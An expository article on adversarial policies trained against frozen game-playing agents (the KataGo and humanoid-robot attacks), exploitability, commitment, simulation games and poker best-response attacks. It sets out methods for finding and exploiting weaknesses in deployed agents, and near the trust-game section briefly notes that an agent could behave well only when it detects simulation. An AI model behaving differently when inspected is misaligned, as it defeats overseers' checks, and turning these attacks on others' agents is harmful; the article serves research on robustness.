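# Adversarial policies trained against frozen reinforcement-learning agents

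## Playing against a policy that does not change

An adversarial policy is a way of playing trained to beat one particular opponent, whose way of playing stays fixed. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained one for a simulated humanoid robot that has to stop another robot from reaching a finish line. The blocker drops to the ground in a contorted heap and never stands up, and the runner falls over without being touched. The adversarial policy wins 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker.

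The runner played well against ordinary blockers. But its training was over, so its policy never changed, and the attackers could play against it as often as they liked. Three years later, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did much the same to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker played so oddly that human amateurs could beat it. Developers publish agents, sell them and put them online, which lets strangers practise against them. A few ideas from game theory and reinforcement learning help explain what the owner loses this way and whether the owner ever gains anything.

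### Policies, games and training

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it observes. The rule can involve chance, as long as the probabilities stay the same, so knowing a policy does not always reveal the next action. The probability that policy $\pi$ picks action $a$ in situation $s$ is written $\pi(a \mid s)$. In the agents discussed here, the policy is a neural network, a function with many adjustable values called weights. Reinforcement learning sets the weights by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a reward, say +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that earned more reward more likely.

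The usual model for two such agents is a Markov game. At each step the game is in some state, such as the stones on a Go board or the positions and speeds of two robots' joints. The players act, a transition rule gives the probabilities of the next state, and each player receives a reward. The game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because even the best policy may be exploitable in a partly cooperative activity such as driving. A careful driver brakes for anyone who steps into the road, and people who know this can take advantage of it. In a zero-sum game, an optimal policy guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent, so an agent that averages less has a flaw.

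Most of the victims in this literature trained by self-play, meaning they played against themselves or their earlier versions. The robot games come from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), in which Bansal and colleagues trained each agent against randomly chosen past versions of its opponent. In sumo wrestling, four-legged robots did best when those versions came from the opponent's whole history, and humanoids did best when they came from the more recent half, perhaps because an early humanoid can't stand up and its opponent learns nothing from it. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to find the easy exploits and harden the agent against them, which leaves the ones that a copy of the agent would be unlikely to try.

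Go programs such as KataGo add a search on top of the network. The network has two outputs that matter for play: a policy head, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Before each move the program grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Starting from the position $x$ on the board, it walks down the tree, and on its own turns it steps to the move $c$ with the highest score

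$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value estimate over the positions already examined at or below $c$, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the policy head's probability for the move, $S$ is the number of positions examined at or below a point in the tree, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves that the policy head rates as probable and the search has rarely examined. On the opponent's turns, the program instead steps to the move that looks worst for itself. When the walk leaves the tree, the program adds the new position to the tree and starts again from the top. When the search ends, the program picks a move at random, with odds that favour the moves it examined most.

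The number of visits is the number of positions the program examines per move, a rough measure of how much computation it uses. During training, the policy head is trained to imitate the result of the search, and the value head to predict who won. Because the search helps choose each move, the same network with 4,096 visits and with no search is two different policies, and an attack that works on one may fail against the other.

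### Why owners stop the learning

A frozen agent no longer learns, so its policy stays the same however often it loses. Most agents are deployed this way, so researchers who freeze an agent before attacking it are not imposing an artificial handicap. Gleave and colleagues observe that engineers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

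The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, separates "learned" AI, which is static once in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Developers of learned AI do their safety work before release. They may collect data in service and train a better version, but the new version must pass safety assurance again, which limits how often they can update. Nobody can qualify each version of a system that keeps learning in flight, and the FAA treats such systems as a subject for research.

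Language models follow the same cycle. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes an imaginary coding assistant whose developer trains it, freezes the weights, evaluates it, and releases it to people who use the frozen version for months. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that what looks like memory in a chatbot is mostly a separate database where the system stores facts about the user and looks them up, while the weights stay the same. These notes make the definition slightly less clear, because an agent that carries them from one game to the next may play the second game differently, but an attacker with a private copy can wipe them before each game. Some experimental models don't follow the cycle, such as the one in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), which edits its own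 network.

Owners freeze an agent because a test is evidence of how it will behave next month only if it has not changed by then. Freezing also makes an attacker's practice games useful, because the attacker later faces the same agent it practised against.

### From two players to one

Suppose the victim is frozen. Write $\alpha$ for the adversary (the agent in training) and $\nu$ for the victim. In the full game the next state depends on both their actions, through the transition rule $T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$, and so does the adversary's reward $R_\alpha$. But the victim's action is now just a draw from a fixed distribution, $a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$. Gleave and colleagues fold that draw into the rules and get a new transition function and a new reward:

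$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s').$$

The left-hand sides no longer mention the victim. Averaging over its possible actions makes this plainer. The probability that the adversary, acting in state $s$, lands in state $s'$ is

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu),$$

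and these probabilities are the same in every game. If the runner veers left 70% of the time when the blocker lies down, then for the blocker "lie down" is simply an action that sends the runner left with probability 0.7. A gust of wind with the same odds would pose the same problem.

When the opponent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces a Markov decision process, the single-player problem that ordinary reinforcement learning addresses. The attacker looks for a policy that maximises the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t R'_\alpha$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ (0.99 in the robot experiments) makes later rewards count slightly less. The same reduction works with more than two players. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) applies it to a seven-player board game, where fixing the policies of six players turns their moves into random events in the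 seventh player's environment.

Freezing the victim's policy keeps $T_\alpha$ the same from game to game. If the victim kept learning, $T_\alpha$ would change, and an attack that worked in one game might fail in a later one. Even an attacker who knows every rule of the game doesn't know $T_\alpha$, because it depends on the victim's policy, so the attacker has to learn from play.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022) states the reduction for a fixed policy that is also Markov, meaning that it looks only at the current state. A victim that remembers earlier moves can act differently in two situations that look identical to the adversary. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) proves that finding the best reply to a policy with memory is computationally hard in the worst case, assuming that a standard problem about learning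 from noisy data is as hard as conjectured. Many of the robot victims had networks with memory, yet Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against them with mixed but often good results.

### Best responses and exploitability

The policy that does best against one given opponent policy is the best response to it. Let $v(\pi, \sigma)$ be the average result for a player who uses $\pi$ against an opponent who uses $\sigma$. In a zero-sum game the opponent's best response $b(\pi)$ is whichever $\sigma$ makes $v(\pi, \sigma)$ smallest. The minimax value $v^*$ is the most that a player can guarantee against every opponent:

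$$v^* = \max_{\pi} \min_{\sigma} v(\pi, \sigma).$$

Exploitability is how far a policy falls short of that guarantee when it meets its best response. In the notation of Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, slightly simplified,

$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi)).$$

It is zero for an optimal policy and positive for any other. Where the two seats differ, as black and white do in Go, the convention in *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for research on games, is to average over both seats. (The two minimax values then cancel, so one can compute the average from the best responses alone.)

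Exploitability can be calculated by hand in rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If a frozen player throws rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, an opponent who always throws paper beats rock and loses to scissors, for an average of $0.50 - 0.25 = 0.25$ points a round. Always throwing rock would average 0, and always throwing scissors would lose 0.25, so paper is the best response. The minimax value of the game is 0, which either player can secure by throwing each option a third of the time, so the frozen player's exploitability is 0.25.

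The bias is easy to find. In a sample of $n$ throws, the observed share of rock has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / n}$, which is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 throws. The true share is nearly 17 points above an unbiased player's one third, so a thousand throws establish the bias beyond reasonable doubt, and a hundred would already suggest it. A human opponent would presumably notice the losses and change strategy. The frozen player keeps losing an average of a quarter of a point per round for as long as its opponent exploits the bias.

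But always throwing paper is a poor strategy in general. An opponent who always throws scissors beats it every round, yet loses to the frozen player by 0.25 a round. So paper beats the frozen player, the frozen player beats scissors, and scissors beats paper. Game theorists call this non-transitivity. Wang and colleagues look for it as evidence of a real attack, because it suggests that the adversary wins by exploiting a specific weakness in its victim. A program that beat KataGo simply by being better at Go would be less interesting.

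In large games nobody can compute the best response exactly; Go has around $10^{172}$ possible states. Reinforcement learning finds an approximation, some adversary $\sigma$ that is no better than the best response and probably worse. This gives an inequality that runs in only one direction:

$$v^* - v(\pi, \sigma) \le \delta(\pi).$$

When a trained adversary wins, the victim is at least that exploitable. A failed attack is only weak evidence that the victim is robust, because longer training or a better algorithm might produce an adversary that wins.

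Exploitability can also be too coarse a measure. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line with a program that always resigns. Both lose every game to their best response, so both are maximally exploitable, though nobody would call them equally good. For games that end in a plain win or loss, it therefore makes sense to also measure how much training an attacker needs to find the exploit.

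### What the attacker can see

That cost depends heavily on the attacker's access to the victim.

| The attacker has | What this allows | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Records of past games | Studying the victim's moves in positions that happened to arise | Black-box |
| Live games | Choosing moves and seeing the replies, at a pace the owner controls | Black-box |
| Unlimited sampled actions | Running millions of training games | Black-box |
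| The network, on any input | Reading its outputs for positions that no game has reached | Gray-box |
| The weights | Inspecting the network's internals, or starting the adversary from a copy of the victim | White-box |

These levels hardly differ in rock-paper-scissors, because the game has only one situation and a thousand recorded throws contain almost everything worth knowing. In Go, the records cover positions that ordinary players reach, and a flaw that has survived years of ordinary play probably lies elsewhere. The attacker has to be able to repeatedly steer the game into positions outside those records and see what happens.

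Gleave and colleagues gave the attacker unlimited access to actions sampled from the victim's policy but no other access to the victim, which was enough to train each adversary for 20 million time steps. An attacker who has to send every query to the owner's server is more constrained, and research on related attacks treats needing more queries as a drawback. *SEBA* (2025), which fools fixed robot controllers by altering their camera images, reports how many times the attacker queries the victim during training and at each step of the attack.

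An attacker who can run the victim's network on chosen inputs can also plan around its replies. Wang and colleagues let their adversary search ahead, and used KataGo's own network to choose the moves at the victim's turns in the search tree. The adversary could then plan for this particular opponent, mistakes included. Anyone with a copy of the victim running on their own machine has this kind of access. KataGo's weights are also public, so the adversary could have started as a copy of KataGo. Wang and colleagues started it from random values instead, partly because a copy might just have become a stronger Go player. The exploiter in the Diplomacy study did start as a copy of the fixed model.

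Game records alone are far more useful once someone else has found a winning strategy. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the trained adversary's games and then used the same strategy to beat top Go programs without help from a computer.

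## What game theory says a known policy can lose or gain

A player with a minimax policy in a zero-sum game can publish it without weakening its guarantee, because the guarantee already holds against an opponent who knows the policy and replies as well as possible. However, the policy is not designed to exploit weak opponents. As Timbers and colleagues note, throwing rock, paper and scissors equally often only ties, on average, with a player who always throws rock.

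In a two-player zero-sum game, an informed opponent can exploit any policy that is not minimax. In large games, that probably includes every agent anyone has trained. The minimax policies in these games are the ones that form a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. *SUB-PLAY* (2024), a study of attacks on agents that see only part of their surroundings, points out that self-play is not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in finite training. The owner of a real agent therefore has to ask how much an informed opponent can gain and how hard it is to find out how.

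### One winning line is enough

White's compensation for moving second in Go usually includes half a point, which rules out draws. Neither player has hidden information, so one of the two colours can force a win. If a deterministic program, which always plays the same move in the same position, plays that colour and loses once, its opponent can beat it again as often as they like by repeating the same moves, because the program will make the same replies.

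Its exploitability is therefore all or nothing. Either no sequence of moves beats the program, or one does and wins every future game. (With the other colour even a perfect player loses to its best response, so no policy falls short of the guarantee.)

Randomness makes a known policy slightly harder to exploit. If the program gives the expected reply 90% of the time at each of 20 moves, a memorised line runs to its end in $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of games. A trained adversary can do better because it also learns what to do when the program deviates.

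So the more useful measure is how hard the exploit is to learn. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that learned to beat a chess program saved after 50,000 batches of training, but failed against versions saved after 100,000 batches or more. They suspect that the attacker never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. There were presumably still plenty of lines of play that would beat those versions, since even the fully trained program could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5 of its difficulty settings, but they had become harder to find.

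### Knowing the probabilities and knowing the draw

So far the opponent has known at most the policy's action probabilities, which is different from knowing which action the policy will draw this time.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point if the coins match and loses a point if they don't. The minimax policy is to show heads half the time, and knowing this doesn't help an opponent. But an opponent who can give up $c$ points to run a copy of the player's program in advance, and see which side it will show, earns $1 - c$ every round. For any $c$ below 1, this beats playing without that information, and the minimax policy gives no protection against it.

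Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, use a version of matching pennies in which one player guesses the other's number from 1 to $N$, winning 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong. A blind guesser is right once in $N$ rounds on average and so averages $2/N - 1$ points, while a guesser who simulates the other player is always right. Simulation therefore gains the guesser $2 - 2/N$ points per round, which is 1 point in ordinary matching pennies ($N = 2$) and 1.98 points when $N$ is 100. The better randomness protects a player, the more that player loses when the other can predict the choice. Kovařík et al. also prove that in every zero-sum game, whatever amount is deducted from the simulator's payoff for simulating, the option to simulate never leaves the simulator below their minimax value or the simulated player above theirs.

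The timing of the randomness also matters. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, imagine a player called Bob who sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors for him. If the robot rolls dice during the game, an opponent who reads its policy sees three equal probabilities and can't predict its move. If Bob instead rolls the dice at home and sends a robot that can play only the move he rolled, the overall odds are the same, but an opponent who inspects the robot knows what it will play.

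Many agents resemble the second kind of robot. If an agent always takes its highest-rated action, anyone who knows its policy can predict its next move. Programs that do randomise usually compute their random numbers from a starting number called a seed. The same seed and inputs give the same numbers, so an attacker who has the code and learns the seed can reproduce every draw. The policy is then effectively deterministic, and a sequence of moves that beats it once will beat it every time. A seed that the attacker cannot guess, or a physical source of randomness, prevents this.

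In games like Go, where players take turns and see everything, some optimal policy is deterministic, so a perfect player could publish its weights and random seed without losing anything. An imperfect player has a reason to keep its seed secret, because an opponent who knew it could predict the player's next mistake. In games with simultaneous moves or hidden cards, even a perfect player may need to keep its random choices secret.

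The adversaries of Gleave and colleagues trained on the victim's sampled actions, so they had only the probabilities to work from and could not foresee any particular action. In one variant of Wang and colleagues' attack on KataGo, the adversary ran the victim's entire search at each of the victim's turns in its own search tree. This multiplied the computation needed for training and play by the victim's search budget, so against a victim with 4,096 visits, the adversary's search took about 4,096 times as much computation. That extra computation is an example of the cost $c$.

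### Gaining from commitment

When others learn a policy, its owner may lose but cannot gain in a zero-sum game, though the owner can gain in other games. Here the leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at once, the leader plays Up, which gives one point more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays Left, so the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to Down, visibly and irrevocably, the follower's best reply is Right, and the leader gets 3.

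An even mixture of Up and Down is better still for the leader. The follower then expects 0.5 from either column, and the leader averages 3.5 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour by playing Right. The tie-break hardly matters, because with Up at 49% the follower strictly prefers Right and the leader still averages 3.49.

The example comes from *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006), which also gives a method for finding the leader's best mixture in any two-player game of this kind. For each follower action, a linear program finds the leader's best mixture among those to which that action is a best reply. The leader then chooses the best of these mixtures. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that a leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as that player's Nash equilibrium payoffs when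 both players move at once. Most of the paper's conclusions fail with three or more players.

The leader gains only because the policy is frozen. A leader who could still switch after the follower settled on Right would switch to Up and collect 4. The follower would anticipate this and play Left, returning the leader's payoff to 2. The result of the draw must also stay secret. A follower who learns it will play Left against Up and Right against Down, which lowers the leader's average from 3.5 to 2.5, less than the 3 from committing to Down.

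These results concern the best policy to commit to, whereas a trained agent has whatever policy training produced. If a leader is frozen at playing Up 60% of the time, the follower plays Left and the leader averages 1.6, less than in the equilibrium without commitment. Training may also produce a better policy by chance. If an agent rewards cooperation, as some language models do, an opponent trained against it may well learn to cooperate.

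### Paying to look

The theory of commitment lets the follower see the leader's policy for free. Running somebody else's agent usually costs something, and Kovařík and colleagues build that into the game. They give one player a single extra action, "simulate". If the other player is about to play $b$, simulating earns

$$u_1(\text{simulate}, b) = \max_a u_1(a, b) - c,$$

and the simulated player gets whatever results from the simulator's best reply $a$. The simulated player cannot react to the simulation. If $c$ is very high nobody simulates, and the game is the same as before. If $c$ is negative because someone subsidises simulation, the simulator always looks, and the other player is in effect a leader committing to one action.

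In their main example Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI to manage them. If the AI cooperates, the two split a profit of $50,000. If it defects, Bobble takes the full $150,000. Alice fears the worst and walks out, so neither earns anything. Bobble then shares some of the source code, which lets Alice spend $7,000 on a programmer who can find out what the AI will do. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

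| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Alice can't simulate every time in equilibrium. If she did, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save her $7,000 by trusting blindly. So both players mix. If the AI defects with probability $d$, Alice is indifferent between trusting and simulating when

$$25(1-d) - 100d = 25(1-d) - 7,$$

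which gives $d = 0.07$. Bobble gets 25 from cooperating and 150 from defecting on an Alice who trusts blindly, so Bobble is indifferent when she trusts blindly one time in six. She simulates the other five times. On average Alice earns $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, where both used to earn nothing.

Lowering the checking cost $c$ makes Bobble more honest but doesn't change how often Alice checks. Her checking rate of five-sixths depends only on Bobble's payoffs, which don't include $c$. Her gain is $25 - 1.25c$, which falls to zero when $c$ reaches 20. The old equilibrium also still exists at a cost of 7, because Alice does best to walk out without checking if Bobble defects at least 72% of the time.

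Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version for generalised trust games, in which one player's credible commitment to a single action would leave both players better off than any equilibrium of the original game. Barring certain ties, simulation creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to all the old ones, provided it reduces the simulating player's payoff by a small enough amount.

In this game, Alice learned the AI's actual action. In their 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues let her learn only its probabilities, and simulation no longer sustains cooperation. The payoffs are slightly different: cooperation earns 20 each, defection moves 100 from Alice to Bob, and simulation costs 2. Once Alice has simulated, the 2 is spent whether or not she trusts the AI, so she will trust any AI that cooperates more than $100/120$, or 83.3%, of the time. Bob therefore has no reason to send one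 that cooperates more often than that. But at 83.3%, trusting the AI earns Alice nothing on average, which doesn't cover the 2, so she doesn't simulate. Bob may then as well send an AI that always defects.

The problem goes away if Alice can also trust Bob partially and the robot can't tell which kind of trust it has received. Suppose partial trust earns each of them 10 if the robot cooperates and moves only 25 from her to him if it defects. Bob now has to keep the cooperation rate at $75/85$, about 88.2%, or Alice will switch to partial trust, which pays him less. At that rate, full trust is worth about 5.9 to her, so she gains by paying 2 to look.

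Simulation can also leave people worse off. In one of the 2023 examples, two founders would each make 100 from a joint startup, but one of them then locks the profit behind a four-letter password. The other could steal it by guessing the password, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means jail, so they don't try. If they can cheaply simulate the choice of password, the theft becomes easy, and the founder with the password refuses the venture. Both would therefore prefer simulation to be too expensive to use. Learning only the probability of each password does no harm here, because a randomly generated password remains secret.

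Even the simulator can end up worse off when simulation is free and voluntary. In another of their games, the simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1 when neither can simulate the other. Free simulation adds a second equilibrium, in which the simulated player switches to an action that would make no sense without simulation. The simulator foresees this action and chooses the best response to it, which gives the simulator 1 and the other player 2.

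All of this assumes that the copy Alice inspects is the agent she later meets. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the other party could hand over fake source code or change the code afterwards. They also note that an agent that can tell simulation from reality could behave well only in the simulation.

### Why self-play leaves weaknesses behind

Anyone who trained an agent by self-play might reasonably have expected little of this to matter in zero-sum games. Self-play teaches an agent to resist the exploits that come up during training, so after enough rounds none should remain.

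Theory partly supports this hope. In fictitious play, an idealised relative of self-play that George Brown described in 1951, each player repeatedly makes the best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. In two-player zero-sum games, those averages converge to minimax policies. In practice, self-play usually trains an agent against recent versions of its opponent rather than the average, finds only approximate best responses, and stops after a finite time.

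In rock-paper-scissors, if each version of a player responds only to the last one, the versions cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats its predecessor but is as exploitable as a player can be. A developer who releases the latest version therefore releases an exploitable player, even though the average over all the versions plays each option a third of the time and can't be exploited.

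Training also searches mostly among policies close to the current one, because it changes the weights a little at a time and reinforces whatever wins more. It can therefore settle in a local equilibrium, where neither side can improve its policy by a small change, even though some very different policy would win easily. The robot blocker that wins by lying on the ground may be an example. A good blocker that slouches slightly probably just blocks worse, so self-play would have been unlikely to reinforce the small changes that lead to lying down.

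Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that self-play relies on the assumption that a version that beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones. This holds in a transitive game, where every agent $v$ has a rating $f(v)$ and the result of a match between $v$ and $w$ is $f(v) - f(w)$. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between agents such as neural networks splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins and losses cancel out over all possible opponents.

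Their disc game is purely cyclic. Each agent is a point in a disc, and the result for $v$ against $w$ is

$$v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1.$$

The agent at the centre ties every match, so no opponent can exploit it, but self-play never moves towards it. The best response to an agent on the rim is the point a quarter-turn clockwise from it, so four best responses bring self-play back to its starting point. Small training steps each push the agent sideways, so it circles while drifting outwards.

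Developers also cannot rule out cycles by looking at match results. Balduzzi and colleagues observe that an agent that seems simply inferior may be part of a cycle that nobody has seen in full. For example, someone who had watched only rock play paper would conclude that paper was the better player.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that in games people actually play, the cyclic part shrinks as players improve. They picture a game as a spinning top, with skill as the height and non-transitivity as the width. The middle is wide because mediocre players have many styles that beat one another in cycles. At high skill, style matters less and the stronger player usually wins. If that is right, cycles may hinder self-play early on but should matter little for an agent as strong as KataGo.

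Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go has this wide middle by constructing a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Each strategy begins by filling its own half of the board in an order that encodes its identity number. The 180 points there allow $180!$ orders, which is more than $2^{1000}$. Each player then looks up both numbers in a table that assigns the winner, and the assigned loser loses on purpose. Nobody would play like this, but the proof shows that the rules allow cycles this large.

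The evidence for the narrow top comes from samples. For most of their nine games, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 agents from standard search programs, varying the search depth and random seed and including some agents that tried to lose. Their version of Go used a three-by-three board. Even noughts and crosses has more than $10^{567}$ strategies that behave differently, so any sample covers only a tiny fraction of them. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the same shape in records of human games from two online chess servers, and *JiangJun* (2023) finds it in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess). In the Xiangqi games, cycles are most common among players who win between 40% and 60% of the time.

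All of this is decent evidence about people and programs that try to play well in general, but the samples contain few if any adversaries trained against a single victim. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may find very weak strategies that happen to beat a particular opponent, and they mention the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. Their training experiments also give some reason for caution, because training cycled through strategies in all of the real-world games when each new agent only had to beat a small population of earlier ones. Training reached the strongest strategies in almost every case once the population passed a critical size, but nobody can calculate that size in advance for a large game.

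Adding a single adversary can change how strategies are grouped when measuring the width of the top. Czarnecki and colleagues compute a Nash equilibrium over all the sampled strategies, group together those it uses, then remove that group and repeat the calculation on the rest. Suppose a sample contains KataGo, a human amateur, and the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained, which beats KataGo and loses to amateurs. Each player beats one of the others and loses to the other, so the equilibrium uses all three and the amateur is in the top group with KataGo. Without the adversary, KataGo would be in that group alone.

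## Exact and learned measurements in poker and other small games

In a small enough game, a computer can calculate the best response to a policy exactly, so nobody has to train an adversary to find out how exploitable the policy is. *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved*, by Bowling, Burch and colleagues, reports 288 decision points in Leduc poker, a research game with six cards and two rounds of betting. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, the smallest form of poker that people play competitively, has about $3 \times 10^{14}$ decision points.

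The best-response calculation works backwards from the ends of the game. At each of the responder's decisions, it weights each hand the opponent might hold by how likely the frozen policy was to reach that point with it, then picks the action with the best average result. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues made this practical for limit hold'em in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, using a method that can often avoid going through the whole game tree.

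In no-limit hold'em, players choose how much to bet. The version played in computer competitions has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, far too many for an exact calculation, so researchers use approximate attacks. They can measure how much these attacks miss in small games, where the exact calculation is possible.

### Local best response

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) presents local best response, an attacker that needs no training. It plays ordinary hands against a poker bot. It requires gray-box access because it must know how the bot would act with every hand the bot might hold.

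Each player holds two private cards, one of 1,326 possible pairs. The attacker starts by treating every pair that doesn't include one of its own cards as equally likely. After each of the bot's actions, the attacker multiplies each pair's probability by the chance that the bot would have acted that way with that pair, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the bot raises 90% of the time with two aces and 10% of the time with a seven and a two, a raise multiplies the odds of the aces relative to the seven and two by nine.

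The attacker then values each of its options as if nobody will bet again afterwards. Folding is worth 0. If the pot is $P$, calling costs $k$, and the attacker would win a showdown with probability $w$, then calling is worth

$$wP - (1-w)k.$$

For a bet of $b$ on top of the call, the attacker also works out the chance $f$ that the bot folds, and its own chance $w'$ of beating the hands that don't fold. The bet is worth

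$$fP + (1-f)\big[w'(P+b) - (1-w')(k+b)\big].$$

Suppose the pot is 10, there is nothing to call, and the attacker has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 4. If the bot folds to a bet of 10 half the time, and the attacker has a 30% chance of winning when the bot calls, the bet is worth $5 + 0.5 \times (6 - 7) = 4.5$, so the attacker bluffs.

As with any attack, its average winnings are only a lower bound on what a best response would win.

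Lisý and Bowling tested the attack on four bots from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. They measured winnings in multiples of the big blind, a forced bet that serves as the unit of stakes. At its best settings, the attacker won 5.06 big blinds per hand from Hyperborean 2013, 4.79 from Hyperborean 2014, 4.02 from Slumbot and 3.30 from Act1. All four bots lost more than they would have by folding every hand, which loses 0.75 big blinds per hand.

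The competition results gave no indication of these losses to the attacker. Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in 2016, and every match among the top three ended with a margin below 0.024 big blinds per hand. Slumbot beat Act1 head to head but lost more to the attacker than Act1 did.

The bots' developers had all used much the same method. They grouped similar hands together, allowed only a few bet sizes, approximately solved this simplified game, and translated the solution back into real poker. Grouping the hands seems to have made the bots exploitable more than limiting the bet sizes did. The attacker won its 4.02 from Slumbot using only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets, which simplified games of this kind almost always include.

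However, the attacker's results depend heavily on its settings. It tends to make large bets too early, before it has learnt much about the bot's cards. With 56 bet sizes available in all four rounds of betting, it won only 0.76 big blinds per hand from Slumbot. When Lisý and Bowling made it check or call through the first two rounds, it won 3.76.

The attacker did worst against a bot that distinguished every hand but had solved a game with only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all-in. Using the same two sizes, the attacker lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, although an exact best response limited to those sizes would have won 0.09. With 56 sizes in the last two rounds, the attacker won 2.40, so the first test alone could have made the bot look hard to exploit.

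### Learning the best response

To make a method that would work outside poker, Timbers and colleagues replaced the assumption that nobody bets again with a value function learned from play. Their approximate best response combines tree search with a neural network. Before each move, the attacker repeatedly draws a possible hand for the victim, using the same exact probabilities as local best response, and simulates play from there. On its own simulated turns, it balances moves that look promising against moves it has tried less often, much as KataGo's search does. On the victim's turns, it uses the victim's own policy to choose the move. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates how much the attacker will win from it. The network learns from the search and the results of games, as KataGo's does.

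If the victim's policy is slow to run, or returns actions without their probabilities, the attacker can search with an approximation of it. This weakens the attack, but the attacker's winnings against the real victim are still a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

Timbers and colleagues also attacked Go and chess programs, where no exact answer is available. In limit hold'em they could compare the learned response with the exact one. These are the winnings against three very simple players, in big blinds per hand, added over the two seats:

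| Victim | Exact best response | Learned response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 2.27 | 2.31 |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 7.96 | 5.69 |

The learned response won 97% of the maximum possible from the player who always calls and 90% from the random player. Local best response did slightly better against the caller, who never bets, as the method assumes. It won only 65% from the random player.

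Results were similar against more sophisticated victims in small games. Against a Leduc poker agent trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the learned response won 4.46 of a possible 4.78, again over both seats. It also recovered between 95% and 99.9% of the exact figure against rough approximations of equilibrium play in Goofspiel, a bidding card game, and in small versions of the pursuit game Scotland Yard.

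These percentages are encouraging, but they depend on the attack as well as the victim. In an early version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues reported 99% against random play in hold'em but only 69% against the player who always calls. The later rise from 69% to 97% is due entirely to the attacker, because always calling is exactly as exploitable as it was then. Without the exact figure for comparison, a reader of the early version could have mistaken the attack's shortcomings for robustness in the victim.

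In no-limit hold'em, the learned response won 49.7 big blinds per hand from a player who always calls, where the best possible is about 50. The best plan against such a player is to wait until all the cards are out and go all-in with any hand that is more likely than not to win. But the learned response won only 1.26 big blinds per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot, less than a third of the 4.02 that local best response had won from the original. The reconstruction may differ somewhat from the original, but the most likely explanation is that the learned response missed most of the possible winnings, even though it trained on about 130 of Google's specialised AI chips. An attacker that finds 95% of the possible winnings in a small game may therefore find a much smaller share in a large one.

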